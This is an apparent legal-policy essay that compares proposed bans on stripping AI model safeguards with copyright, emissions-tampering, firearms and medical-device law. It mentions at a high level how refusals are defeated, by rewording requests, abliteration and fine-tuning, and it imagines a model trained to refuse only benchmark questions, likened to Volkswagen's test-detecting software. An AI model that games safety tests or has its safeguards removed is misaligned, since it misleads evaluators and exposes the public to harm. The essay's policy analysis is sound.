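The rules on access controls do not fit a model's refusals. A refusal blocks access to an answer, but the answer does not exist until the model generates it, and text without a human author gets no copyright protection. The rules on copy controls do not fit either, because they protect only measures that limit the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does not prevent anyone from copying anything.

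Henderson and Lemley add that refusals are too fragile to look like access controls, because even rewording a request in the past tense can defeat them. This is the weaker part of their argument, since the judge in the DeCSS case held that an access control need not be strong. In 2024, researchers and the Justice Department supported an exemption for AI safety research. The Copyright Office decided that researchers did not need one because getting around a model's guardrails was not circumvention under Section 1201, the same conclusion Henderson and Lemley reached.

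The best argument on the other side is based on models sometimes memorizing parts of their training data. If a model has memorized a novel and its developer has trained it to refuse to recite the text, that refusal arguably controls access to a copyrighted work. Abliteration tends to weaken refusals in general, so someone who wanted only chemistry answers might unlock the novel as well. The statutory verbs "remove, deactivate, or impair" describe abliteration rather well. The Suno ruling also supports this argument, because it shows that a protected work can be free to the public and still have an access control.

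A developer who brought this claim would still face several obstacles. The novel's copyright owner must have authorized the protection, and most developers have no such agreement with the writers whose books are in their training data. The statute also describes a measure that gives people access when they supply the right information or follow the right process, whereas a flat refusal gives users no authorized way to reach the text. Finally, the developer would have to admit that its model contains copyrighted books, which authors suing AI companies are trying to prove.

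A developer could get around most of these problems by writing a short story, training the model to memorize it, and having the model recite it only to users who give a password. The developer would own the copyright in the story, and the password would be the authorized means of access. Anyone whose tampering released the story without the password might therefore have circumvented an access control. In California, where *MDY* applies, such a claim might survive a motion to dismiss. A court that followed *Chamberlain*, a case about garage-door openers, would probably see the story as a trivial copyrighted work used to control something else. Even if the developer won, the law would protect only the password lock on the story, so a hobbyist who removed the model's refusals about weapons and left that lock working would not be liable.

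Protecting safety training would therefore take a new statute, and simply replacing "access to a work" with "safeguard" in the existing wording would leave a large gap. Section 1201 bans the tools that unlock a film but not distributing the unlocked film, because ordinary copyright law already covers that. No equivalent law covers distributing a model whose safeguards have been removed. The accounts that post thousands of these models supply the finished product rather than the tool, so a removal ban would need a separate clause to reach them.

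## How does the ban on emissions defeat devices work?

The US Clean Air Act forbids people to disable a vehicle's pollution controls, or to make, sell or install parts that disable them. Unlike copyright law, which protects whatever lock an owner chooses to put on a work, the Act protects only equipment that a manufacturer installed to meet a government standard. It does so for the sake of people who breathe the air near the road, so its purpose is much closer than copyright law's to that of a ban on removing AI safeguards.

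Most of the disputes concern diesel engines, which produce soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. Newer diesel trucks have a filter for the soot and a system that sprays a urea solution, known as diesel exhaust fluid, into the exhaust to break down the nitrogen oxides. A computer controls both. Tuning shops sell hardware and software that switch both off, and owners call a truck altered this way "deleted".

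### The two bans

Both bans are in section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act. One prohibits anyone from removing an emission control or making it inoperative. Before a vehicle reaches its first buyer, this ban applies regardless of what the person knew. After that, it applies only to people who act "knowingly", so a mechanic who breaks a sensor by accident has not violated it.

If a ban on removing AI safeguards also used the word "knowingly", it would protect people who weaken a model's refusals by accident. It might not protect someone who fine-tuned a model on medical notes expecting its refusals to weaken, because acting knowingly doesn't usually require a bad purpose.

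The supply ban applies to anyone who makes, sells, offers or installs a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to bypass, defeat or disable an emission control, and if they know or have reason to know that sellers offer it or buyers use it for that purpose. A part can have several principal effects. The Clean Air Act test depends on what the part does, whereas copyright's main test for a circumvention tool depends on what its maker designed it to do.

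Congress built up these bans over decades. In 1970 it banned manufacturers and dealers from tampering with vehicles they had sold. In 1977 it added repair shops, leasing companies and fleet operators. In 1990 it extended the ban on tampering to everyone, including people working on their own trucks, and added the ban on parts that defeat emissions controls. A legislature reluctant to punish hobbyists for removing safeguards from models could likewise start with businesses.

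The law has several exceptions. A mechanic may disconnect a control to repair it, or to reach something behind it, if the control works properly afterwards. Owners may convert a vehicle to a clean alternative fuel, and they need not use the manufacturer's parts for repairs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, may also exempt new vehicles for research, training or national security. This research exemption is a better template for AI safety researchers than the repair exception. The repair exception would not help most of them, because someone who removes a model's safeguards to study it rarely restores them.

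### Penalties per vehicle and per part

The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section treats each tampered vehicle and each illegal part as a separate offense. Congress set the maximum penalty at $25,000 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer who tampers, and $2,500 per vehicle or part for anyone else. Inflation adjustments have raised these to $59,114 and $5,911, according to *Statutory civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

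A shop that sold 1,000 devices could therefore owe up to $5.9 million. Judges can set a much lower penalty, and must consider how serious the violation was, what the seller gained and whether the penalty would put the seller out of business. They would need the same discretion under a ban on removing AI safeguards. If each download of a free model with its safeguards removed counted as a part, a hobbyist whose model was downloaded 100,000 times could owe up to about $591 million.

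### Volkswagen and other manufacturers

The EPA also uses the term "defeat device" for something a manufacturer builds into a vehicle. Before selling a new model of car or truck, a company must get a certificate of conformity, which the agency issues after tests show that the vehicle meets the standards. A dishonest manufacturer can pass by making a vehicle that is clean only during the test.

The regulations start from a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any element of design, including software, that senses something such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Under the eCFR's *Definitions* for heavy-duty engines, such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

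- The official test already substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than the engine needs in order to start.
- The engine is for an emergency vehicle, and the device prevents a loss of power when the emission controls are not working normally.

CustomsMobile's *Definitions*, which reproduces the rule for cars and light trucks, has the same four exceptions. The second is the most open to abuse, because a manufacturer can describe many kinds of shortcut as engine protection. To counter this, the eCFR rules on defeat device investigations put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that its design has no defeat device. The EPA may also test a vehicle in any conditions that occur in normal driving.

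Volkswagen's software is the most famous example. It tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It could recognize a test because a car on test rollers follows a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

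Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software. About half a million were in the United States, according to *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

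The engine maker Cummins later paid the largest penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act. The EPA says Cummins installed defeat devices on more than 600,000 Ram pickups. The settlement requires the company to repair at least 85% of the vehicles within three years or face further penalties.

Cases like these suit a regulator well because one company is responsible, has money and records, and can recall the vehicles. The AI equivalent would be a developer who trained a model to refuse the questions in well-known safety tests and little else. A duty on developers could address this, but a ban on tampering with models after release would not.

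### Half a million tampered pickups

Nobody can order a recall when owners remove the controls themselves. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (November 2020), the EPA's civil enforcement staff estimated that owners and shops had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 trucks from 2010 through 2019. The estimate drew on about five years of investigations and covered heavy pickups of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds, such as Ford's F-250.

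That was about 15% of the diesel trucks of this kind sold with emission controls in that period. Over their lifetimes, the tampered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles. According to the report, as quoted by Green Car Reports, this has the same effect on air quality as adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the roads.

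The investigators used device sales records, inspections and interviews, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. The report states that it does not estimate how common tampering is, because it counts only what the agency found in its own cases. The true total is probably higher, since the count leaves out cars, motorcycles and large commercial trucks, and CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020) quotes the staff's belief that tampering occurs in most or all categories of vehicle. However, the count may also include some vehicles whose owners bought a device but never installed it.

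The EPA put California's total at roughly 9,000 tampered pickups, and Streetsblog NYC (2020) calculates that the state would have had 51,000 at the national rate. The article attributes the difference to California forbidding every business in the supply chain to sell or install a long list of tampering products, and to the regular smog checks these trucks must pass. The fivefold difference is large, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two policies, and the EPA's total partly reflects where federal investigators looked.

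The EPA made sellers of these parts a national enforcement priority. It found numerous companies and individuals making or selling hardware and software designed specifically to defeat emission controls. Penalties accumulate with each device, so a single case could ruin a seller. The EPA used its case against Performance Diesel as a warning in an enforcement alert (EPA, 2020). Yet The Day reported that many retailers advertised the devices openly online and often escaped penalties, partly because agencies had too few resources.

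It is hard to say whether the campaign reduced the number of tampered trucks. According to DieselNet (2020), the agency's report appears to have been the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of tampering, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with. Anyone who wants to judge a removal ban by its results should start counting stripped models before the ban takes effect.

### Cases against eBay and EZ Lynk

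In 2023 the government sued eBay over car parts that other people had sold through its website. Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024) puts the number of allegedly illegal parts at 343,011. A judge in New York dismissed the case in 2024. As Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* explains, the court held that eBay was not the seller and had not caused the sales. It also held that eBay was immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Justice Department appealed, then moved to drop the appeal in April 2025.

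The government did better against EZ Lynk, whose product is closer to AI software. EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port, along with a phone app and online storage. Drivers use them to download "tunes", files that reprogram the vehicle's computer. Outside technicians write the tunes, and many are "delete tunes" that switch off emission controls. EZ Lynk argued that it only provided the system and that Section 230 protected it.

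In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit allowed the suit to go ahead in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk lost all three disputes over the wording of the parts ban. The company argued that its system was a tool, like a GPS unit, and not a "part or component" of a vehicle. The judges replied that the law covers any part intended for use with a vehicle, which includes a device that plugs into one.

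The company also said that its system had no effect on emissions until someone added a delete tune. The court looked instead at how customers used the system. Many of the available tunes were delete tunes, hundreds of online posts described using them, and within three months investigators found more than 50 advertisements for vehicles whose emissions controls had been deleted with EZ Lynk. In 1987 a trade group for parts manufacturers asked Congress to punish only sellers who intended the tampering, arguing that a part might have several important uses, but Congress did not add that requirement.

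The evidence of knowledge came mostly from a Facebook group that EZ Lynk helped to run. The company's support staff had helped customers with delete tunes, and one customer thanked them by writing "I love the way my truck is now being deleted!" Staff had also clicked "like" or "love" on similar posts. The court held that a company can be responsible for what its employees know.

On immunity, the judges pointed to allegations that EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of delete tunes before it launched the product. If that is true, the company helped create the illegal files as well as hosting them. The judges decided only that the government's allegations would be enough if proved, so EZ Lynk could still win on the evidence. The distinction between hosting files and helping to make them would also matter to any website that offers stripped models.

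The "principal effect" test would weaken the defense that a stripped model is primarily designed as a general assistant, because liability would depend on whether defeating safeguards is one of the product's main effects. But a stripped model is more like a truck whose emissions controls have been removed than like the part used to defeat them, so this wording, like copyright law's, would need an extra clause to cover finished models.

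### Race cars

People who build race cars say the ban was never meant for them, and the regulations partly support this view. The eCFR's *What general actions does this regulation prohibit?* allows owners to modify certified off-road machines, such as dirt bikes, if the machines are used solely for competition. An owner who then rides the machine for any other purpose violates the tampering rules.

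The dispute is about ordinary cars that people convert for racing. The EPA has maintained that the act contains no exemption for a vehicle certified for the road, even if the owner never drives it there again. In 2015, the agency proposed to state this in a regulation. Racers and the parts industry protested that amateurs had raced converted cars for decades, and the agency withdrew the wording in 2016. Members of Congress have introduced several versions of the RPM Act, a bill that would protect such conversions.

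The racers have a fair point, because a car that spends a few hours a month on a track adds little to smog. But an exemption based on use is hard to enforce against sellers, because a shop can label any delete kit "for competition use only" but can't control where the customer drives. Some of the posts in the EZ Lynk case described deleted trucks that their owners drove every day on public roads. Someone who posts a model with its safeguards removed could just as easily label it "for research use only".

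### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Section 203(a)(3) carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors brought criminal cases under another part of the act, which forbids tampering with monitoring equipment. They argued that this covers a truck's diagnostic computer because it monitors the truck's emissions. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases against people who make, distribute or install defeat devices.

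President Trump then pardoned people the department had already convicted. CBS News' *Trump announces pardons for pollution violators prosecuted for "fixing their car"* reported six pardons on July 3, and Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, counted nine in total. Trump blamed the prosecutions on the Biden administration, but Hughes (2026), in *President Trump Pardons 9 More Diesel Tuners*, points out that most of the investigations and convictions took place at least partly under Trump.

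At least one of these cases is poorly described as "fixing their car." In that case, the business took in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling the monitoring software on diesel trucks, for up to $4,500 a truck. The prosecutor said the trucks then emitted 30 to 1,200 times as much pollution as legal ones. The owner received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, less than 1% of what the business had taken in.

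In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Diesel Truck Liberation Act, which would stop the federal government from requiring these emission controls. The EPA has made smaller changes through guidance. In August 2025 it urged manufacturers to reprogram diesel vehicles so that they no longer lose power abruptly when the exhaust fluid runs out, and in February 2026 it told farmers they may temporarily override emission controls to make repairs. The override guidance mostly restates the repair exception Congress wrote in 1990.

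Some owners want the controls gone to get better mileage, more power or a different look. Others complain that the systems break down and leave them with a truck they can't use. The EPA's rules give that complaint some support, because the exception for emergency vehicles covers a clogged soot filter and an empty fluid tank. A farmer or a long-distance driver can have the same trouble as a fire crew but doesn't get the exception. Industry representatives told Reichley's outlet, Cronkite News, that truckers and parts makers needed clearer and more workable rules.

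Health advocates answer that other people breathe the exhaust. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association cited a 2020 study in which medium and heavy trucks made up 6% of vehicles on the road but produced 59% of the nitrogen oxides and 55% of the particle pollution. Bender said the standards "are only as good as their enforcement". Will Humble, a former head of Arizona's health department, was less worried about the long term because the rules haven't changed and a later president could start enforcing them again.

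Civil enforcement may be weakening too. In November 2026, SEJ's *DOJ Environmental Unit Meant to Protect People Has Started Dropping Cases* cited reports that the administration had gutted the Justice Department's environmental division. A removal ban would be just as vulnerable to a change of government, particularly if it turned many ordinary users who find the safeguards a nuisance into offenders.

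### Certificates, tests and inspections

Investigators can enforce the tampering ban by comparing a vehicle with its certified design. A manufacturer's application for a certificate describes the vehicle's emission controls in detail, and the certificate covers only the configurations in that application. An investigator can therefore see that a truck's filter is missing or that its software is different. The EPA does not have to prove that the truck harmed anyone.

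Open-weight models have no certified baseline, because no regulator has approved a description of how the original should behave. Developers publish the original weights, so anyone can show that a copy is different. But that doesn't prove a safeguard was removed, because almost every useful modification also changes the weights. The Clean Air Act protects only devices that a manufacturer installed "in compliance with regulations". Developers generally add refusals by choice, so a removal ban that copied those words would protect almost nothing until some other law required safeguards.

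Pollution is also easier to measure than how readily a model helps with a crime. A laboratory can measure the grams of nitrogen oxides a truck emits over a standard driving cycle, and a second laboratory should get a similar number. Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the wording, as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot showed. A regulator could agree on a fixed set of questions for comparing a model with a baseline, but it would have to keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to refuse only those questions, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to reduce emissions during tests.

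Finally, a truck's owner must register it with the state to drive it. States can refuse to register a tampered vehicle, and those with smog checks test the same truck repeatedly. Even so, The Day's article expresses doubt that emissions testing alone can stop tampering. A stripped model on a home computer is never registered or tested. Inspectors could examine models on public download sites and in commercial services, but not the copies that people already have.

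Tampering also spreads more slowly among trucks than among models. A delete tune is easy to copy, but someone still has to install it on each truck, often for a fee. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, anyone can download the altered copy and use it without further work.

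## How does firearms law treat modification?

US firearms law bans certain modified weapons and the parts that convert them, and a person can go to prison just for having either. That is harsher than copyright law or the Clean Air Act, neither of which makes it an offense to own the altered product. The usual example is the switch, a small device that converts a semiautomatic pistol, which fires one shot per trigger pull, into one that keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger down.

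Legislators have used four techniques against modifications like this. They ban both the converted weapon and the conversion part, treat some unfinished or disabled items as weapons, protect serial numbers, and, in a few states, bar dealers from selling pistols that are easy to convert.

### A switch counts as a machine gun

Congress has restricted machine guns since 1934. The Internal Revenue Code's definition covers any weapon that "automatically" fires more than one shot, without reloading by hand, for each "single function of the trigger". It also covers parts for converting other weapons, so under federal law someone who has a switch, a part that converts a pistol to automatic fire, possesses a machine gun even without the pistol.

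Before 1986, the federal definition of a machine gun mentioned only a "combination of parts" meant for conversion, so it was unclear whether a single part counted. Congress then added any single part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for conversion. That test is narrower than the "primarily designed" test in copyright law or the "principal effect" test in the Clean Air Act. Software that only deletes a model's refusals might meet even the firearms test, but a model with its refusals removed would not if it can also do other things, such as translate letters.

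Another 1986 provision, section 922(o) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to transfer or possess a machine gun. It exempts government bodies, people acting under their authority, and guns lawfully owned before the ban took effect. The maximum sentence is ten years, according to *Michael Cargill, Plaintiff-Appellant*, an appeals court opinion on Leagle. Prosecutors don't have to show who installed the switch or that the owner planned to shoot anybody.

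The exception for older guns would work badly for AI models. The stock of machine guns from before 1986 cannot grow, and it shrinks as they wear out. If a ban exempted models that people already had with their safeguards removed, anyone could keep copying them, and an investigator would have trouble telling an old copy from a new one.

### What the recovery figures show

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces these laws, recovered 5,454 conversion devices from 2017 through 2021. Everytown, a gun-control group, says this was 570% more than in the previous five years, which implies a little over 800 in that period. In January 2025 ATF reported that the number recovered in crimes rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023. In a separate set of cases from 2017 to 2021, ATF found that conversion devices made up 1,704 of 3,122 illegal firearms, or almost 55%. These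 counts come from different collections of cases, so they don't form a single series.

The ban on possession was in force the whole time, so it did not keep switches rare. But the figures can't show how many there would have been if shops had been free to sell them. Part of the rise may also reflect better recording, since CBS News reports that ATF added a separate tracing category for conversion devices in 2023. And police seize switches because they are illegal, so a rise in seizures can mean more switches, more police effort or both.

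A better measure would be what share of the pistols used in crimes had a switch, especially if researchers could track that share before and after a change in the law. Takedown counts would have the same weakness as evidence about a ban on removing safeguards, since they would rise whenever hosting sites looked harder for violations.

### Bump stocks and the limits of a technical definition

In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival, using rifles fitted with bump stocks. A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly bumps against the shooter's finger. ATF had decided on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In 2018 it reversed that position and gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed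 in two bump stocks and sued to challenge the new rule.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The majority reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot is a separate "function of the trigger" no matter how quickly the next one follows. It also reasoned that the rifle doesn't fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the non-trigger hand.

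Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, read "function of the trigger" as the shooter's own act, a single pull that starts continuous fire. She also noted that an ordinary shooter fires about 60 rounds a minute with a semiautomatic rifle and 400 to 800 with a bump stock attached, while a military M16 in automatic mode fires 700 to 950. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, had little doubt that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock, but he said Congress could amend the law. Bills to do so had been stalling since 2017.

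ATF has since stopped regulating forced reset triggers, another rapid-fire accessory, as machine guns, and it agreed to return the ones it had seized. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (2026) reports that ATF promised not to send them into states that ban them.

A removal ban could fail the same way if it described a technique. Suppose a statute aimed at abliteration forbade editing a model's weights to delete its refusals. Someone could get much the same result by fine-tuning the model on new examples, and a defendant would cite *Cargill* to argue that the statute's wording didn't cover fine-tuning. An agency could not count on broadening the definition later unless the statute clearly gave it the power to add new methods.

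Defining the offense by its effect could also make the law too broad. The Supreme Court noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire, but also that people can bump-fire an unmodified rifle by hand at a rate that rives a machine gun's. A limit on how fast a rifle can fire might therefore ban ordinary rifles. Likewise, a ban on any model that answers dangerous requests would cover base models, which were never trained to refuse, and perhaps intact models that answer when a user rewords the question.

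### Gun kits and the word "readily"

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to get a license, run background checks and keep sales records, and it requires manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. It applies to any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a bullet. Companies selling kits of gun parts argued that a kit is not yet a weapon, and sold them without following these rules. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that brought the more complete kits under the act.

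In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion used the "Buy Build Shoot" kit as its example. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. Gorsuch observed that people often name an unfinished thing by what it is for, as when someone calls a flat-pack IKEA kit a table.

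The act lists starter guns as weapons, which provided a basis for comparison. A starter gun fires blanks at sporting events, and someone without special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour. The kit required no more time or skill, so it also qualified as a weapon. The challengers replied that Congress had mentioned collections of parts in other definitions but not in this one. That was probably their best argument, but it showed only that this definition is narrower than some others, and they needed to show that no kit could meet it.

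The Court did not settle how incomplete a kit has to be before it falls outside the act. Gorsuch compared the question to asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. The factors listed in ATF's rule are the time, expertise and equipment needed to finish the kit, how easy the work is, and whether the other parts are available.

The starter gun example influenced the decision in this case more than the word "readily" did, which is a good reason for drafters to put a concrete example in the statute. The word "readily" would be dangerous in a removal ban because almost any open-weight model with safety training is easy to convert. The Waterloo researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 models they tried. A model can also become easier to convert without being changed, because the tools improve. The Gun Control Act can use a broad definition because sellers can still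 sell the products it covers, with a license and records. A law that used the same words to ban models outright would come close to banning open weights.

### Serial numbers

Section 922(k) forbids people to ship, receive or possess a gun with a removed or altered serial number if the gun has ever crossed state lines. Knowingly doing so carries a maximum of five years in prison under *18 U.S.C. § 924*. Federal law forbids the removal itself only for machine guns and other specially regulated weapons, under *26 USC 5861*.

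Possession of a gun with its serial number removed is much easier to prove than the removal itself. An officer can see that the number is gone, but usually can't tell who filed it off or when. A law on AI models could likewise ban possession of a model whose safeguards have been removed, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to find the person who removed them.

A serial number lets police trace a gun through the dealer's records to a buyer, but it doesn't make the gun safer to use. Most open-weight models have no such records because people download and repost the files freely. A protected identifier might therefore show which model a copy came from, but not who had it. It also wouldn't preserve the model's refusals. This part of firearms law is a model for protecting labels, as China's rule on AI-generated pictures does.

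### Pistols that are easy to convert

An ordinary pistol is not a machine gun under federal law, even though ATF says a conversion device can turn a semiautomatic gun into one in seconds. The legal definition of a machine gun includes weapons that someone can readily "restore" to automatic fire, which describes a disabled machine gun but not a pistol that never fired automatically. In the same section, Congress wrote "readily converted" for weapons with a bore of more than half an inch, so its use of "restore" for machine guns probably matters.

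California has moved toward the broader idea with AB 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law bars licensed dealers from selling or transferring a "machinegun-convertible pistol", with penalties that increase for repeat violations. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1127* gives the starting date as July 1, 2026, and shows that the definition depends on the shape of a part inside the pistol. The law does not change the rules on converted guns, which CalMatters notes were already illegal under state and federal law, with some exceptions.

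The definition is as technical as the one in *Cargill*, but here the state wants manufacturers to design around it. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a concession for those that change only the features that made a pistol convertible. If the pistol is already on the state's list of approved handguns, it can be retested without meeting two newer safety requirements. A July 2025 version of the bill, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), also required the gun industry to take reasonable steps to prevent people from installing converters. A comparable rule for AI would impose a design duty on developers rather than ban people from modifying their models.

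New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws, according to the office of Assemblymember Gabriel (2026), who co-wrote AB 1127. The National Rifle Association and two other groups sued California, then voluntarily dropped the case. The federal government filed its own suit on July 1, 2026, alleging that the law effectively bans shops from selling Glock and Glock-style pistols and so violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *United States v. State Of California*). The Justice Department argues that people commonly use these guns for lawful purposes, according to Reason's *The DOJ challenges Virginia's 'assault firearm' law and California's Glock ban* (2026).

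Edwards (2026) reported in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* that a judge refused to halt the California law in July. The Justice Department asked for an injunction later that month, according to Knighton (2026) in *DOJ Files for Injunction Against California's Glock Ban*. No ruling on that request seems to have been reported by early December.

Connecticut's law has fared worse in court so far. Glock and a gun industry group sued over it, and on September 30, 2026, Judge Kari Dooley blocked the state from enforcing it. The judge objected that the state had "no adequate explanation" for treating a pistol made that day as acceptable and an identical one made 24 hours later as too dangerous to sell (Hutchison 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). The ruling is preliminary, and Connecticut is still defending the law.

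The Second Amendment does not cover AI models, but the judge's point about dates is a problem for any rule that applies only to new products. Legislators exempt existing products because it is fairer to the people who sell and own them, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with a claim that the product is too dangerous to sell. A duty that covered only future open-weight models would face the same objection, and older models would remain available for anyone to strip of their safeguards.

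### Printed switches

When Congress passed the Gun Control Act, most people could not afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Cheap 3D printers and stronger plastics have changed that. According to ATF, police reported recovering almost 1,600% more privately made guns in crimes in 2023 than in 2017, and these recoveries increasingly include conversion devices. In one case ATF describes, investigators found several rifle conversion devices and a 3D-printed pistol that worked when the agency examined it.

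The federal definition covers parts, and a design file is probably not a part until somebody prints it. California is trying to restrict the files themselves. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) announces a February lawsuit accusing the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew of distributing code for printing guns and switches to people with no license to manufacture firearms. The defendants may well argue that publishing code is speech.

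Proposals from 2026 would instead require 3D printers to block gun parts. The printer's software would have to distinguish a switch from harmless clips and brackets, and each false match would stop a lawful project. The requirement would not affect printers that people already own. Owners might also replace the software, so legislators would soon have to consider forbidding that too. Such a ban would be an anti-circumvention law for printers, with much the same difficulties as one for AI models.

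### A switch compared with a stripped model

The federal ban on switches can be so strict because almost nobody has a lawful use for one. Apart from the older guns, its exceptions are for governments and people acting under their authority. A stripped model has several lawful uses, including security testing, research and fiction that an ordinary model won't generate. If section 922(o) applied to stripped models, NCITE might be exempt when it shows them to Congress, because the Department of Homeland Security supports its work. An independent group like Tech Against Terrorism would need a government to authorize its tests. A novelist would have no exception and could face ten years in prison for possessing a stripped model.

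Enforcement also achieves different things for pistol switches and stripped models. When police seize a switch, there is one fewer in circulation, and anyone who wants another must make or buy it, but deleting one copy of a model doesn't affect the others. A switch is also more directly dangerous because it makes a pistol fire faster every time, whereas a stripped model's instructions may be wrong, and a person still has to carry them out.

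Removal software is the closer match, since some of it has no purpose except to remove refusals. A ban on such tools could borrow the "solely and exclusively" test and leave ordinary fine-tuning software alone. But such a ban would accomplish fairly little, because people who download a model with its refusals already removed never need the tool.

The possession ban carries over better to models that someone has altered for a single criminal purpose. Britain already bans possession of image generators made or adapted to create child abuse images. Like the switch ban, this offense can be severe without punishing many people who have a good reason to own the banned item.

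## Who may modify a medical device?

A person who alters their own insulin pump at home generally breaks no US medical device law, but a company that makes the same change to pumps it sells may need government permission first. Under device law, the result depends mostly on who made the change and whether the product is in commerce, whereas federal firearms law punishes possession of a converted pistol regardless of who converted it. A removal ban modeled on device law would leave alone most people who remove a model's safeguards for their own use, and would regulate those who supply such models to others.

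### Products held for sale

Section 331(k) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids altering a device's labeling, or "the doing of any other act" to the device, if the device is being held for sale after crossing state lines and the act leaves it "adulterated or misbranded". Roughly, a device is adulterated if it doesn't meet quality rules or lacks a required approval, and misbranded if its labeling is misleading or the seller skipped a required filing.

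The words "any other act" don't specify a technique, so they avoid the weakness that bump stocks exposed in the definition of a machine gun. The main limit is the phrase "held for sale", which covers used devices as well as new ones and can cover a doctor's equipment. In *United States v. Kaplan* (2016), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a urologist who had reused plastic needle guides meant for a single patient. The doctor had not sold the guides, but using them to treat paying patients counted as holding them for sale.

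A removal ban with the same condition would cover a startup like Abliteration, which sells altered models. It might miss the many hobbyists who post models with their safeguards removed for free, although a free copy can do as much harm as a paid one. It would be better for a drafter to use the phrase "offer to the public" from copyright law's bans on supplying circumvention tools.

### Repair and remanufacturing

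Hospitals rely on outside firms to maintain their equipment, and those firms need to open, adjust and test it. Copyright law has an exemption for breaking digital locks to repair medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing.

FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) defines servicing as repair or maintenance that returns a device to its original maker's specifications. Remanufacturing is any act that significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency applies its regulations.

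A technician who sharpens a surgical drill for the first time, restoring its original shape, is servicing it. If repeated sharpening has worn the coating off the cutting surface so that the drill cuts badly, the same work counts as remanufacturing. Fitting a wheelchair with a motor that makes it go faster than its maker intended is also remanufacturing, because improvements count as changes. Several small changes can add up to a significant one. The FDA looks at the work a firm did, so a firm can't avoid the rules by calling itself a repair shop.

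Under the guidance, removing, modifying or bypassing a safety feature, such as an alarm or a fuse, is also likely to be remanufacturing. The rules for software are even stricter. The FDA lists 13 kinds of software work that probably aren't remanufacturing, including installing the maker's updates, reinstalling the original program and scanning for viruses. Most other software changes probably are, though a firm may document why a particular change is insignificant.

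A remanufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties. It must register with the FDA, list its devices, follow quality rules, and report deaths and serious injuries. If the device needs marketing authorization, the remanufacturer must get it before doing the work. For a moderate-risk device, it must usually show that the altered version is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, including that it is as safe and effective.

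A similar law for AI would not need to explicitly ban the removal of refusals. Anyone who removed them and supplied the modified model would have to show that it was about as safe as the original, which most people who upload such models could not do. A security firm that let only vetted customers use the model might succeed, because it could replace the refusals with other controls.

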